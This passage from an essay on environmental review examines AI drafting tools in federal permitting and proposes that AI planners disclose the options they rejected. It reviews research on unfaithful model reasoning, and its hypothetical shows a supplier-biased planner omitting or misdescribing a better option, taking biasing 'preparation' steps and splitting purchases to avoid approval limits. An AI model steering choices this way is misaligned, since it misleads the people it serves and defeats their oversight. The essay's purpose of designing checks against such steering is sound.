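| Plans improved in total | 10 | 46 |

The researcher would report the same modest effect in both agencies, although the review improved more than four times as many plans in one as in the other. If early caution also removed the plans that were easiest to fix, the cautious agency would look worse than the careless one. A finding that NEPA's effect was cosmetic therefore does not rule out a substantial earlier effect.

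There is some evidence that agencies change projects early. Andrews describes how the Soil Conservation Service made deals with wildlife agencies over the design of its channels, then reclassified the projects as having no significant impact to avoid writing a statement. The streams presumably benefited, but the public was not necessarily part of these deals, and Andrews warned that harms outside the wildlife agencies' interests might never be disclosed. In *NEPA at 50*, Ruple and Tanana (2020) describe a similar practice today, writing that much of modern NEPA work is an effort to show that a project's effects fall below the threshold for a full statement, often by modifying the project. An agency that modifies a project for this reason may reduce the damage while avoiding a thorough comparison with other options.

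The argument from unseen effects is easy to overuse, since defenders of any rule can claim that its best results are invisible. Unseen effects can also be harmful. Steinemann says planners informally eliminate better options, and these leave no record either. Staff may also abandon a good but unusual idea, such as restoring a river instead of building levees, because it would take longer to study than the familiar plan. Nobody has counted these losses to compare them with the bad plans that agencies dropped.

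Bennon and Wilson think it "intuitively follows" that having to study environmental effects leads agencies to somewhat less harmful decisions. That is reasonable, but the size of the effect should depend on how likely scrutiny is. An engineer planning a pipeline who faces an even chance of being sued has a strong reason to fix an obvious weakness early. Someone writing a routine environmental assessment is much less likely to face a judge, though a lawsuit against a colleague or a determined reviewer at another agency may still influence them somewhat.

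Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing similar projects that received different levels of review, a question Stern and Mortimer proposed for future work. This is easier now because the categorical exclusions that agencies have adopted since 2025 let officials approve some kinds of project without the study they used to need. If officials keep choosing the same sites and sizes, the studies probably made little difference to those choices. If the new projects do more damage, the requirement was probably discouraging bad plans. The new administration's different priorities would also affect the result, so researchers would need to compare the excluded projects with others that the same officials still had to study.

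They would also have to measure the projects' actual effects. Agencies often promise to monitor a project's effects after approving it, but according to Stern and Mortimer they rarely do so fully. Without those measurements, even a well-documented switch from one option to another does not show that the environment benefited.

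## AI systems that draft options and give reasons

People wrote the reviews in those studies, so researchers could ask the writers why they had dropped an option. Federal agencies are now testing AI systems that do some of the reading, sorting and writing. Whether such a system could draw up a fair list of alternatives depends on how accurate its facts are and whether the reasons it gives for a choice are the ones that led to it.

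### What the federal tools do

In 2023 the Energy Department started the PermitAI project at its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In an April 2025 memorandum, the president called for better permitting technology across the government, and CEQ then issued an action plan and a common standard for permitting data.

*PermitAI*, a set of slides from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes four tools. SearchNEPA searches more than 140,000 documents covering about 60,000 projects and answers questions about them. EngageNEPA gathers notices of public meetings and comment periods. CommentNEPA sorts letters from the public. WriteNEPA produces a template for a section of an EIS or EA and fills it in with information from sources chosen in advance. About 750 people have tested the tools. The Department of Energy aimed to finish developing them in 2026.

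Pacific Northwest National Laboratory does not describe any of these tools as a way to propose alternatives. An official could presumably use WriteNEPA to draft an alternatives chapter, but the chosen sources would already have to contain the options. SearchNEPA may do more to widen the list, because someone planning a reservoir could look up what other agencies considered in similar valleys. The laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) says it is extending its search tools to companies and the public. Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting*, which calls for public oversight of PermitAI, agrees that a searchable archive could help people understand past decisions. Such an archive could also help a company find the reasons agencies have given for dismissing an option it doesn't want.

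An Interior Department order expands the use of AI in decisions on condition that a "human in the loop" remains, according to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The firm expects project opponents to raise concerns about AI in their lawsuits. In *Using AI in NEPA Review*, Saren (2025) asks whether an EIS written by AI could survive in court.

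### How well AI agents draft a section

*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on drafting. The laboratory and OpenAI built a test of 102 drafting tasks from 22 published EISs. Nineteen specialists who had worked on EISs prepared the tasks. For each task, they picked a section of an EIS, collected the documents behind it and wrote instructions on what a new draft should contain.

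Three coding agents, which are AI systems that can open files, run programs and revise their own work, then drafted each section five times. The researchers also gave the underlying language models the same tasks, but with only a few passages retrieved by a search program. Three language models scored every draft from 1 to 5, using criteria the specialists had written.

| System | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall |
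|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.75 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5 with retrieved passages | 1.90 | 4.11 | 2.41 |

GPT-5 with retrieved passages wrote about as clearly as the agents, but a 2 on this scale means an incomplete draft or one with several factual errors. Someone approving a draft of an alternatives chapter therefore can't take clear prose as a sign that the facts, such as the cost of a rejected option, are right.

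The specialists themselves scored drafts for 25 of the tasks, giving Claude Code 4.10, Gemini CLI 3.43 and Codex CLI 3.19. These scores overstate the agents' typical performance, because the specialists saw only the draft that the language models had rated best out of five. Even so, they found that some Codex drafts would take more work to fix than writing the section from scratch. All three companies have since released more capable models, so current agents would probably do better.

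Only one of the 102 tasks was an alternatives section, and three were statements of purpose and need. Acharya and colleagues explain that such sections rely heavily on what the agency and the applicant supply. This is a fair reason to leave them out of a writing test, but it means the test hardly covers the part of a review where the drafter has the most influence. Alternatives sections were in the hardest of the four groups on the specialists' scale. The agents did at least as well on that group as on the easiest one, but a single example can't show whether they are good at alternatives. The instructions also set out what each section should contain, so an agent could score well without thinking of anything the agency had missed.

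OpenAI (2026) reports that the specialists thought agents could save one to five hours on a subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. It also warns that if the source documents are incomplete, inconsistent or out of date, a model may not point this out unless told to. In the Toledo airport case, an agent that had only Burlington's letter to the FAA would probably have accepted that the company had no viable alternative, as the FAA did. But an agent with web access and an instruction to look for contradictions might have found the press reports of new talks with Fort Wayne in minutes.

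### Questions about finished reviews

*Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test, from the same laboratory, of how well language models read an EIS. Specialists chose ten passages from each of nine EISs, the longest of which had nearly 900 pages. GPT-4 wrote 2,520 pairs of questions and answers from the passages, and the researchers kept 1,590. Specialists checked a sample of 100 and judged 93 percent of the answers correct.

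A program called MAPLE then gave the questions to five models under four conditions. Each model got the question alone, with the whole EIS, with three passages that a search program had retrieved, or with the passage that contained the answer. About half the questions had yes-or-no answers, which the program marked right or wrong. For the rest, three-quarters of the score came from GPT-4's comparison of the facts in the model's answer with those in the expected answer, and one-quarter from a measure of how similar the two answers were in meaning. The table gives average scores in percent.

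| Model | Question only | Whole EIS | Retrieved passages | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0 | 63.7 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.8 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.0 | 61.8 | 72.9 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |

Three of the five models did worse with the whole EIS than with no document at all, partly because the researchers had to shorten long documents to fit the input limits of GPT-4 and Claude. Newer models can take in far more text, so these scores are a poor guide to the models an agency could use today.

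The specialists' sample questions included why an agency had not considered a particular alternative, but Meyur and colleagues do not report a separate score for such questions. A model can answer this kind of question by finding the paragraph where the agency gives its reason. That would help an objector who has 45 days to comment on 900 pages, but it doesn't test whether the reason is good. The method also can't cover an option the EIS doesn't mention, because every question starts from a passage in the EIS.

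### Suggestions that get lost in the sorting

Letters from the public often contain options that an agency has missed. CommentNEPA uses a language model to summarise each letter, extract its concerns with supporting quotations, assign each concern to a category and summarise the categories. Ordinary software then checks that every quotation appears in the letter. In *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) ran the tool on 1,616 letters about four projects and compared its output with what specialists had marked by hand during the agencies' actual reviews. Specialists can correct the tool as it works, but in this test it ran without their help.

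| Project | Letters | Specialists' sentences that the tool also quoted | Tool's sentences that specialists had also marked | Specialists' categories that the tool also chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel factory, South Carolina | 49 | 47% | 91% | 57% |
| Comanche Peak nuclear plant | 82 | 30% | 58% | 42% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 18% | 81% | 49% |
| Western Solar Plan | 1,198 | 24% | 73% | 51% |
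| All | 1,616 | 23% | 74% | 50% |

Most of what the tool quoted was relevant, but it left out more than three-quarters of the sentences the specialists had marked. Some of the gap arises because some specialists mark whole paragraphs to keep the context, while the tool picks a few sentences for each concern. But the tool also missed more as letters got longer, and Raab and colleagues say they do not yet know whether it loses critical information. Someone who has worked out an alternative in detail is likely to write a long letter, so the tool may miss more of what they wrote.

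In a letter about the Western Solar Plan, one commenter asked the BLM to choose Alternative 5, which would open 8.4 million acres to solar projects, instead of its preferred plan, which would open 22 million. The commenter also asked the agency to allow very few variances or none. CommentNEPA described this concern as support for Alternative 5 and left out the condition about variances, though one of the sentences it quoted contained that condition. An official who read only the description would count the letter as support for an existing option, although the commenter had asked for a modified one.

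The tool is much less likely to miss a suggestion that many people make. If *n* people make it independently and the tool catches each mention with probability *r*, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *r* is 0.23, that chance is 23 percent for one letter, 73 percent for five and 93 percent for ten. The true value of *r* is probably higher, because a clear suggestion should stand out from the sentences around it. Still, the best suggestion may come from one person, like the retired test pilot who found the errors in the Chesapeake Bay oyster study. If the tool misses a suggestion, its writer has still raised it in time, so the agency could not fairly claim waiver, but the official would decide without seeing it.

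Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says that the tool cuts the time needed by 94 percent on average, and that in more than ten real uses it sorted comments much as specialists do. These figures come from the developers and do not include a rate of missed suggestions. The tool may have improved since the 2025 test. An agency could use some of the time saved to have a person read the longest letters in full.

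### Invented sources

AI drafting has already put false references into official documents. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that South Africa withdrew a draft policy on AI in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 sources did not exist. A 2025 US government report on children's health cited nonexistent studies. The consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that had similar faults. None of the documents on iAfrica's list is an environmental review.

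Readers could find these errors by looking up each reference and discovering that it was missing. They could check the reason for rejecting an alternative in the same way if the drafter cited a cost study or a survey. If the drafter rejects an option with a general remark about cost, or leaves the option out, readers have no reference to look up.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

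A drafter can also give accurate reasons that had little to do with its choice. In May 2026 a federal court ruled on the government's cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants. According to Ascher (2026), *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, two staff members had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Officials then adopted its answers and explanations as their grounds for cancelling the grants. The government argued that ChatGPT's output had only provided context, but the court held the officials responsible because they had picked the tool, written the question and set the criterion.

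The question limited which reasons could appear in the answers, much as a narrow purpose statement limits which alternatives count. The judge could see this because the exchange was in evidence. An official who receives an AI system's list of rejected options without the instructions that produced it can't tell whether the reasons came from the facts or from the instructions.

Researchers have tested whether a model's explanation mentions what changed its answer. The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. In one version, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

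In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written working mentioned the hint. It did in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

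These rates mean that an official learns little when an explanation does not mention an improper influence. Suppose that in 20 of 100 plans an AI planner favours an option because of a hint in its files, such as the sponsor's stated preference. If the planner mentions the hint a quarter of the time, five plans disclose it. Of the other 95 plans, 15 depended on a hint, so when a plan mentions none, the risk that it was influenced falls only from 20 percent to 16 percent. If the planner mentioned hints 90 percent of the time, the remaining risk would be about 2 percent.

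*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that is closer to a comparison of options. The researchers asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, and separately asked the same question with the two things swapped. Models sometimes answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. This happened in 13 percent of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning, so the better models of early 2025 rarely contradicted themselves on simple comparisons. An official could run a similar check on a planner by asking it to argue for option A over option B, then for B over A, and looking for facts that change between the two answers.

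There is reason to expect more honest explanations when plans are complicated. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it can hardly compare the costs and damage of five dam sites without writing down some of its working, including figures that a reader could then check. A simple preference can still influence a complicated comparison, for example through which sites the model costs first or which estimate it relies on. On the Carmel River, the Corps's staff did careful engineering after they had settled on a dam.

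None of these experiments asked a model to list the options it had rejected, so they don't show how often a model would omit a strong option or describe it so unfavorably that nobody would choose it. Researchers could test this by giving a planner a file in which one option is clearly best, adding a hint that the client prefers another, and asking it to recommend an option and list those it rejected. They would then repeat the task without the hint and compare how often the planner left out the best option or overstated its cost. Few real planning problems have a best option that everyone accepts, so the test would work best on invented cases, which a planner might handle differently from real ones.

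## Requiring an AI planner to show the options it rejected

An AI planner's explanation may leave out factors that influenced its plan, so the person approving the plan needs something else to check. Under a duty modelled on NEPA, the planner would have to submit the alternatives it considered, a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted, and its reasons for preferring its own plan. The approver could then choose one of the other options, ask for more, or reject them all.

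Suppose a small firm keeps its customer records on ageing servers and asks an AI planner what to do. The planner comes from a company that sells cloud storage, and it recommends copying everything to that company's cloud. The firm might see only that plan. If the planner had to show the options it rejected, the firm might also see an option to delete old records first and move only the rest, and the planner's reason for advising against it.

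Developers already build some checks of this kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises them to require a person's confirmation before an agent does anything irreversible, such as making a purchase. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that lists the steps of its plan in plain language and lets the user edit them before the agent acts. Editing helps correct a bad step, but it is less likely to make anyone think of a different plan.

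### Drexler's open agencies and algorithmic impact assessments

The duty combines two older ideas. The first comes from Eric Drexler, who wrote about it at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. He argued against giving a large task to a single AI agent that plans privately and then carries out its plans. In his "open agency" model, generative models draft many plans on request, independent critics help select among them, and separate agents carry out limited steps with budgets and deadlines. Most drafts are discarded. The plans must be written out so that others can act on them, and he suggests that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection".

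Drexler describes roles and allows that large models could fill any or all of them. Using one model for every role is convenient, but it weakens the separation between them. If the cloud company's model drafts the plan and then criticises it, the criticism may have the same bias toward selling storage as the draft.

The other idea is the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of an automated system that its owner or builder writes before using the system. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz et al., 2018) proposed one for public agencies, with public disclosure, a comment period, a chance to challenge the agency and regular renewal. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) sorts this and other schemes into three groups.

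The first group of proposals, which includes an earlier one by Selbst, follows NEPA. The assessor answers open-ended questions at length and must explore the reasonable alternatives. The second group follows the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Companies must describe and justify risky uses of personal data, but they need not publish the result, and the law does not explicitly require them to describe the choices they rejected. Selbst thinks the duty to list protective measures might partly make up for that.

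Canada's government uses a third approach, a questionnaire of about 60 mostly multiple-choice questions. The score determines how many precautions an agency must take. Selbst imagines using the questionnaire on a hiring program that discriminates. It would record that the program used personal data from a single source, but not whether its designers had a second source or why they didn't use it.

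Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wants assessors to look for reasonable alternatives that discriminate less. She draws partly on California's environmental law and prefers a duty that affects the outcome over one that governs only the procedure.

Governments have adopted parts of such a requirement. In the United States, the White House told agencies in an April 2025 memorandum to complete impact assessments for "high-impact" AI, according to ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy. One version of the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard* had a field for "alternatives considered". Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), departments publish a record when they pilot or deploy a tool, and most teams need three to five hours to write one. The guidance advises teams to start the record during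 design. A team that waits until the pilot will list alternatives to a tool it has already chosen, as the Army engineers did with the Carmel River dam.

All these assessments concern the decision to use a system. The proposed duty would apply to each plan the system then drafts, perhaps thousands a year, and the system would write its own account of the options it rejected. Compliance would therefore take less work, but it would also be much easier to submit accounts with no substance.

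### How a planner can comply and still get its way

We can put the firm's choice into numbers. The planner's score represents whatever its training or instructions make it favour, which here is selling storage.

| Option | Value to the planner | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| A: move everything to the supplier's cloud | 9 | 6 |
| B: delete old records, then move the rest | 5 | 8 |
| C: commission a custom system | 1 | 2 |
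| No action | 3 | 4 |

If the firm can only approve or refuse A, it approves, because A gives it 6 points and refusing gives it 4. Requiring the planner to list an alternative doesn't change the decision if the planner lists C, which gives the firm only 2. The firm still approves A, perhaps with more confidence than before. If an employee or a second planner adds B, the firm chooses B and gets 2 more points than it would from A, while the planner gets 4 fewer.

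A regulator could try to make the planner list B itself by auditing its work. If auditors examine 20 percent of plans and find an omitted B half the time, they catch one omission in ten. The planner gains 4 by leaving B out, so the penalty has to exceed 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40, which is more than four times what A is worth to the planner. The threshold would fall to 8 if auditors examined every plan and still found B half the time, or to 20 if they examined a fifth of plans but always found B.

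A penalty as large as 40 points for a missing option will lead a planner to list everything it can think of, just as agencies wrote long statements to protect themselves from lawsuits. The planner could also list B but make it look worse than it is. If it overstated the trouble of deleting old records so that B seemed to be worth 5 to the firm, A would pass again. Auditors therefore have to check the descriptions as well as the list.

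### Whether people use the alternatives they see

The duty is pointless if approvers ignore the extra options. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each person considered two questions about data, including whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and stated their belief before and after looking at AI-generated analysis.

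For one question, people saw a single analysis, which the researchers had deliberately chosen because it gave the highest or lowest result of nine defensible ways of analysing the data. For the other question, they saw three or all nine analyses side by side. The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. Seeing alternatives reduced this movement by about 0.28, but people spent about 138 seconds longer on the task and found it harder.

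Participants rarely thought of alternatives by themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific different model or variable. This supports showing the approver options instead of only inviting questions.

Nine analyses seemed to help slightly more than three, but the difference was uncertain. The analyses came from a collection that human experts had prepared, so participants saw a fair set of options. The experiment therefore shows what B can do for an approver who sees it, but not whether a planner would list it. Five participants said they settled on the middle result. A planner could exploit that habit by placing its own plan between two more extreme ones. The Forest Service's recommended ski resort appeared in that position, beside a larger one.

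### Goals and forecasts

An AI planner's task description is the counterpart of the purpose statement in an environmental review. It may combine the user's request with instructions from the company that supplies the planner. If those instructions define the task as moving the whole database, B does not count as an alternative, much as Fort Wayne did not count once the goal was a hub in Toledo. An auditor can expose this by comparing the user's own words with the goal the planner worked to, and asking why each condition was added.

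Users also narrow their requests without meaning to. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would gladly accept a lower-rated one at less than half the price. The researchers built 175 travel and shopping tasks with similar hidden trade-offs and had simulated users judge the plans. In a small check with 20 people, the majority agreed with the simulation in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the vote was tied in the other.

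On the travel tasks, 12 percent of plans were acceptable to the user when the planner followed the original request. When the researchers added the one missing trade-off to the request, the rate rose to 55 percent. When they removed all the user's stated preferences, it was 8 percent. As the judges said in the Toledo case, a purpose has to exclude something. Otherwise, the planner has trouble finding a good plan among the bad ones.

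The AI agents that tried to revise the request on their own recovered at most 32 percent of the acceptable plans, by a measure that gives more weight to plans the user feels strongly about. They mostly asked about preferences, but showing people concrete plans worked better. A planner should therefore have to include at least one option slightly outside the request, and say which condition it breaks and what the user would gain.

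The no-action forecast is as easy to abuse as the BLM's claim that other mines would replace the Wyoming coal. The planner could predict that the old servers will fail within a year, which would make any plan look better than waiting. But if the planner has many customers, some will refuse its plans, and the supplier, or preferably an auditor, can check whether their servers failed as predicted. This comparison needs some care, because firms that refuse may have had better servers to begin with, but agencies have seldom had as good a way to check their forecasts.

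### Early steps, split tasks and other people's ideas

The planner should submit its options before it does anything that is hard to undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an agent should ask a person when its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. An agent can follow this advice and still bias the choice. For example, it might convert the firm's files to the supplier's format as "preparation". That step would be reversible and cheap, but it would make A less trouble than B, as the Forest Service's road made logging look cheaper.

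A dated log would expose this by showing what the agent had changed before the firm chose. It could also show that the planner worked out the cost of B only after writing its recommendation, which would be suspicious. Working out the cost first would prove little, though, since a model may favour A from the start and work out the other options' costs only for show.

A cost limit can also fail when a task is split into small purchases. If the firm lets its agent spend up to $500 without asking, the agent could make a $3,000 move in eight purchases of $375 and never have to list an alternative. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, because agents normally break work into small steps. The firm can prevent this by setting the limit for the whole task and adding up related purchases. Where the boundary of a task is unclear, the firm can ask whether the agent would have taken the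 step without the larger plan, which was also the useful question about the trees at East Potomac.

Outside suggestions need a different rule from the one the courts developed. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) offers NEPA's comment process as an example for AI, because agencies had to respond formally to every comment. An AI planner could answer every comment in seconds, so a fluent reply would show only that it had received the comment. Its replies should include something the reader can check, such as the suggested option's cost and how the planner calculated it.

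Courts have been strict with objectors who named no alternatives, partly because agencies need time to search for options. That reason largely doesn't apply to a planner that can search again in very little time. The firm should not lose its complaint about B just because nobody there had thought of that option.

A duty to show rejected options also raises the question of who can object. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that the main lesson from environmental assessments is that relationships of accountability matter more than the contents of the report, and points out that people harmed by an agency's action can sue. In the invented case, the firm's customers have the most to lose from a leak of their old records, but if the planner had to show its list only to the approver, the customers would never see it and would have no chance to object.

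### Rules about the result, and who checks

A stricter duty would limit which plans the firm may adopt, as the wetlands rule limits which permits may be granted. It might forbid a plan that exposes personal data if a workable option would expose less. Because B deletes the old records, the duty would rule out A. The planner could evade the duty by calling B impractical, so the firm should presume that B works unless the planner shows otherwise. Testing that claim is easier than it was at Gross Reservoir, because the planner can try B on a copy of the database.

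However, such a rule would give the planner more reason to leave options out. Under the disclosure duty alone, the planner can list B and argue against it. If listing B would automatically block A, the safest way to protect A is to omit B. A rule about the result therefore depends even more on someone else searching for options. It also suits only harms that the firm can define in advance.

The last counterpart is an audit, which takes the place of the court's review. An auditor who checks only that the planner listed three options and gave a reason for each would pass the list with C on it. Auditors can do better by testing the planner on invented cases with a known best option, and they don't have to wait for a complaint.

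### What changes when the drafter is software

An AI planner can draft another option in minutes, so lack of time does not excuse leaving one half developed. But it can just as quickly produce weak options that make its preferred one look better. A sensible rule would require the planner to develop a few options in full and give a short list of the rest.

A planner's log can also preserve the informal early rejections that agencies leave unrecorded. If the planner drafted B and dropped it, the draft could still be in the log. The log will not help if the planner never thought of B, and it will not show how much the supplier's interest influenced the choice.

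An auditor can run an AI planner on the same job again, which nobody could do with the Army's engineers. The auditor can also remove the supplier's name from the instructions, or reword the goal, and see whether the list of options changes. If each run has a 30 percent chance of listing B, five independent runs will list it at least once 83 percent of the time. But if training has taught the model to overlook options that sell less storage, every run may overlook B, and the auditor would need a model from another company.

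An engineer who has spent two years on a dam may resist a colleague who prefers levees, while a fresh copy of the planner has no career to protect and can argue for B. But a penalty doesn't deter a model, so the 40 points have to fall on the supplier, as a fine or a lost contract, or be used in the model's training. If developers train a planner on auditors' findings, it may learn to list the options that auditors usually find and still miss the others.

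If the 138 extra seconds in the experiment applied to each plan, the duty would add almost two hours of work for someone who approves 50 plans a day. They would probably get tired and stop reading. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" as an open question. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites research that explains overreliance on AI as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting. If so, telling approvers to be more careful will do little, and the options need to be quicker to check.

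The duty should therefore cover only plans that are expensive, unusual or hard to reverse. People may want to review only some plans anyway. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, suggests letting users hand over the work while choosing when their approval is required.

It might also help if the planner withheld its recommendation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people who saw a wrong AI suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw no suggestion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on medical emergencies, cites a nutrition experiment in which people engaged more deeply when they saw the AI's explanations without its recommendation. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) describes a similar proposal by the researcher Miller, in which the system gives evidence for and against each option and the person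 draws the conclusion.

The firm could read about A, B and no action before learning which one the planner prefers. This would reduce the recommendation's influence, but the planner would still have chosen the options. Some people would also want the recommendation sooner. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know which analysis the AI recommended, partly to disagree with it.

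### A record of choices, and a planner that steers

The duty would be most useful when the planner is not trying to hide anything. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children. The agent finds the correct price for state residents, and the teacher checks it and pays. On the day of the visit, some of the children turn out to live out of state. A line giving the non-resident price would have prompted the teacher to ask where the children lived.

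Records would also help people who were not there when the plan was approved. Selbst expects companies to be able to undermine the substance of an impact assessment, but thinks the documents can still inform later policy, because that does not require full compliance. If a planner's records show that it rejected deleting old records 10,000 times on legal grounds, a lawyer can check whether the law forbids deletion. Even C would be informative in large numbers, because a supplier could be asked why its planner always lists a hopeless alternative.

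The claim that the duty would stop a planner from steering the decision is much stronger. In the invented case it does not, because the planner chooses which options to list, describes them and predicts what happens if the firm waits. How often a real planner would leave out option B is still unknown. This is most uncertain for the planners that most need watching, because their suppliers gain the most from the omission.

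A second planner, working from the same files and the user's original request, addresses the problem more directly than a longer list from the first planner. If the second planner found B only half the time, the firm would get 7 points on average instead of 6, without a penalty of 40. The firm would have to pay for two planners and read two sets of options, which is reasonable for moving a customer database but excessive for ordering paper. The firm would gain little if both planners came from the company that sells the storage.
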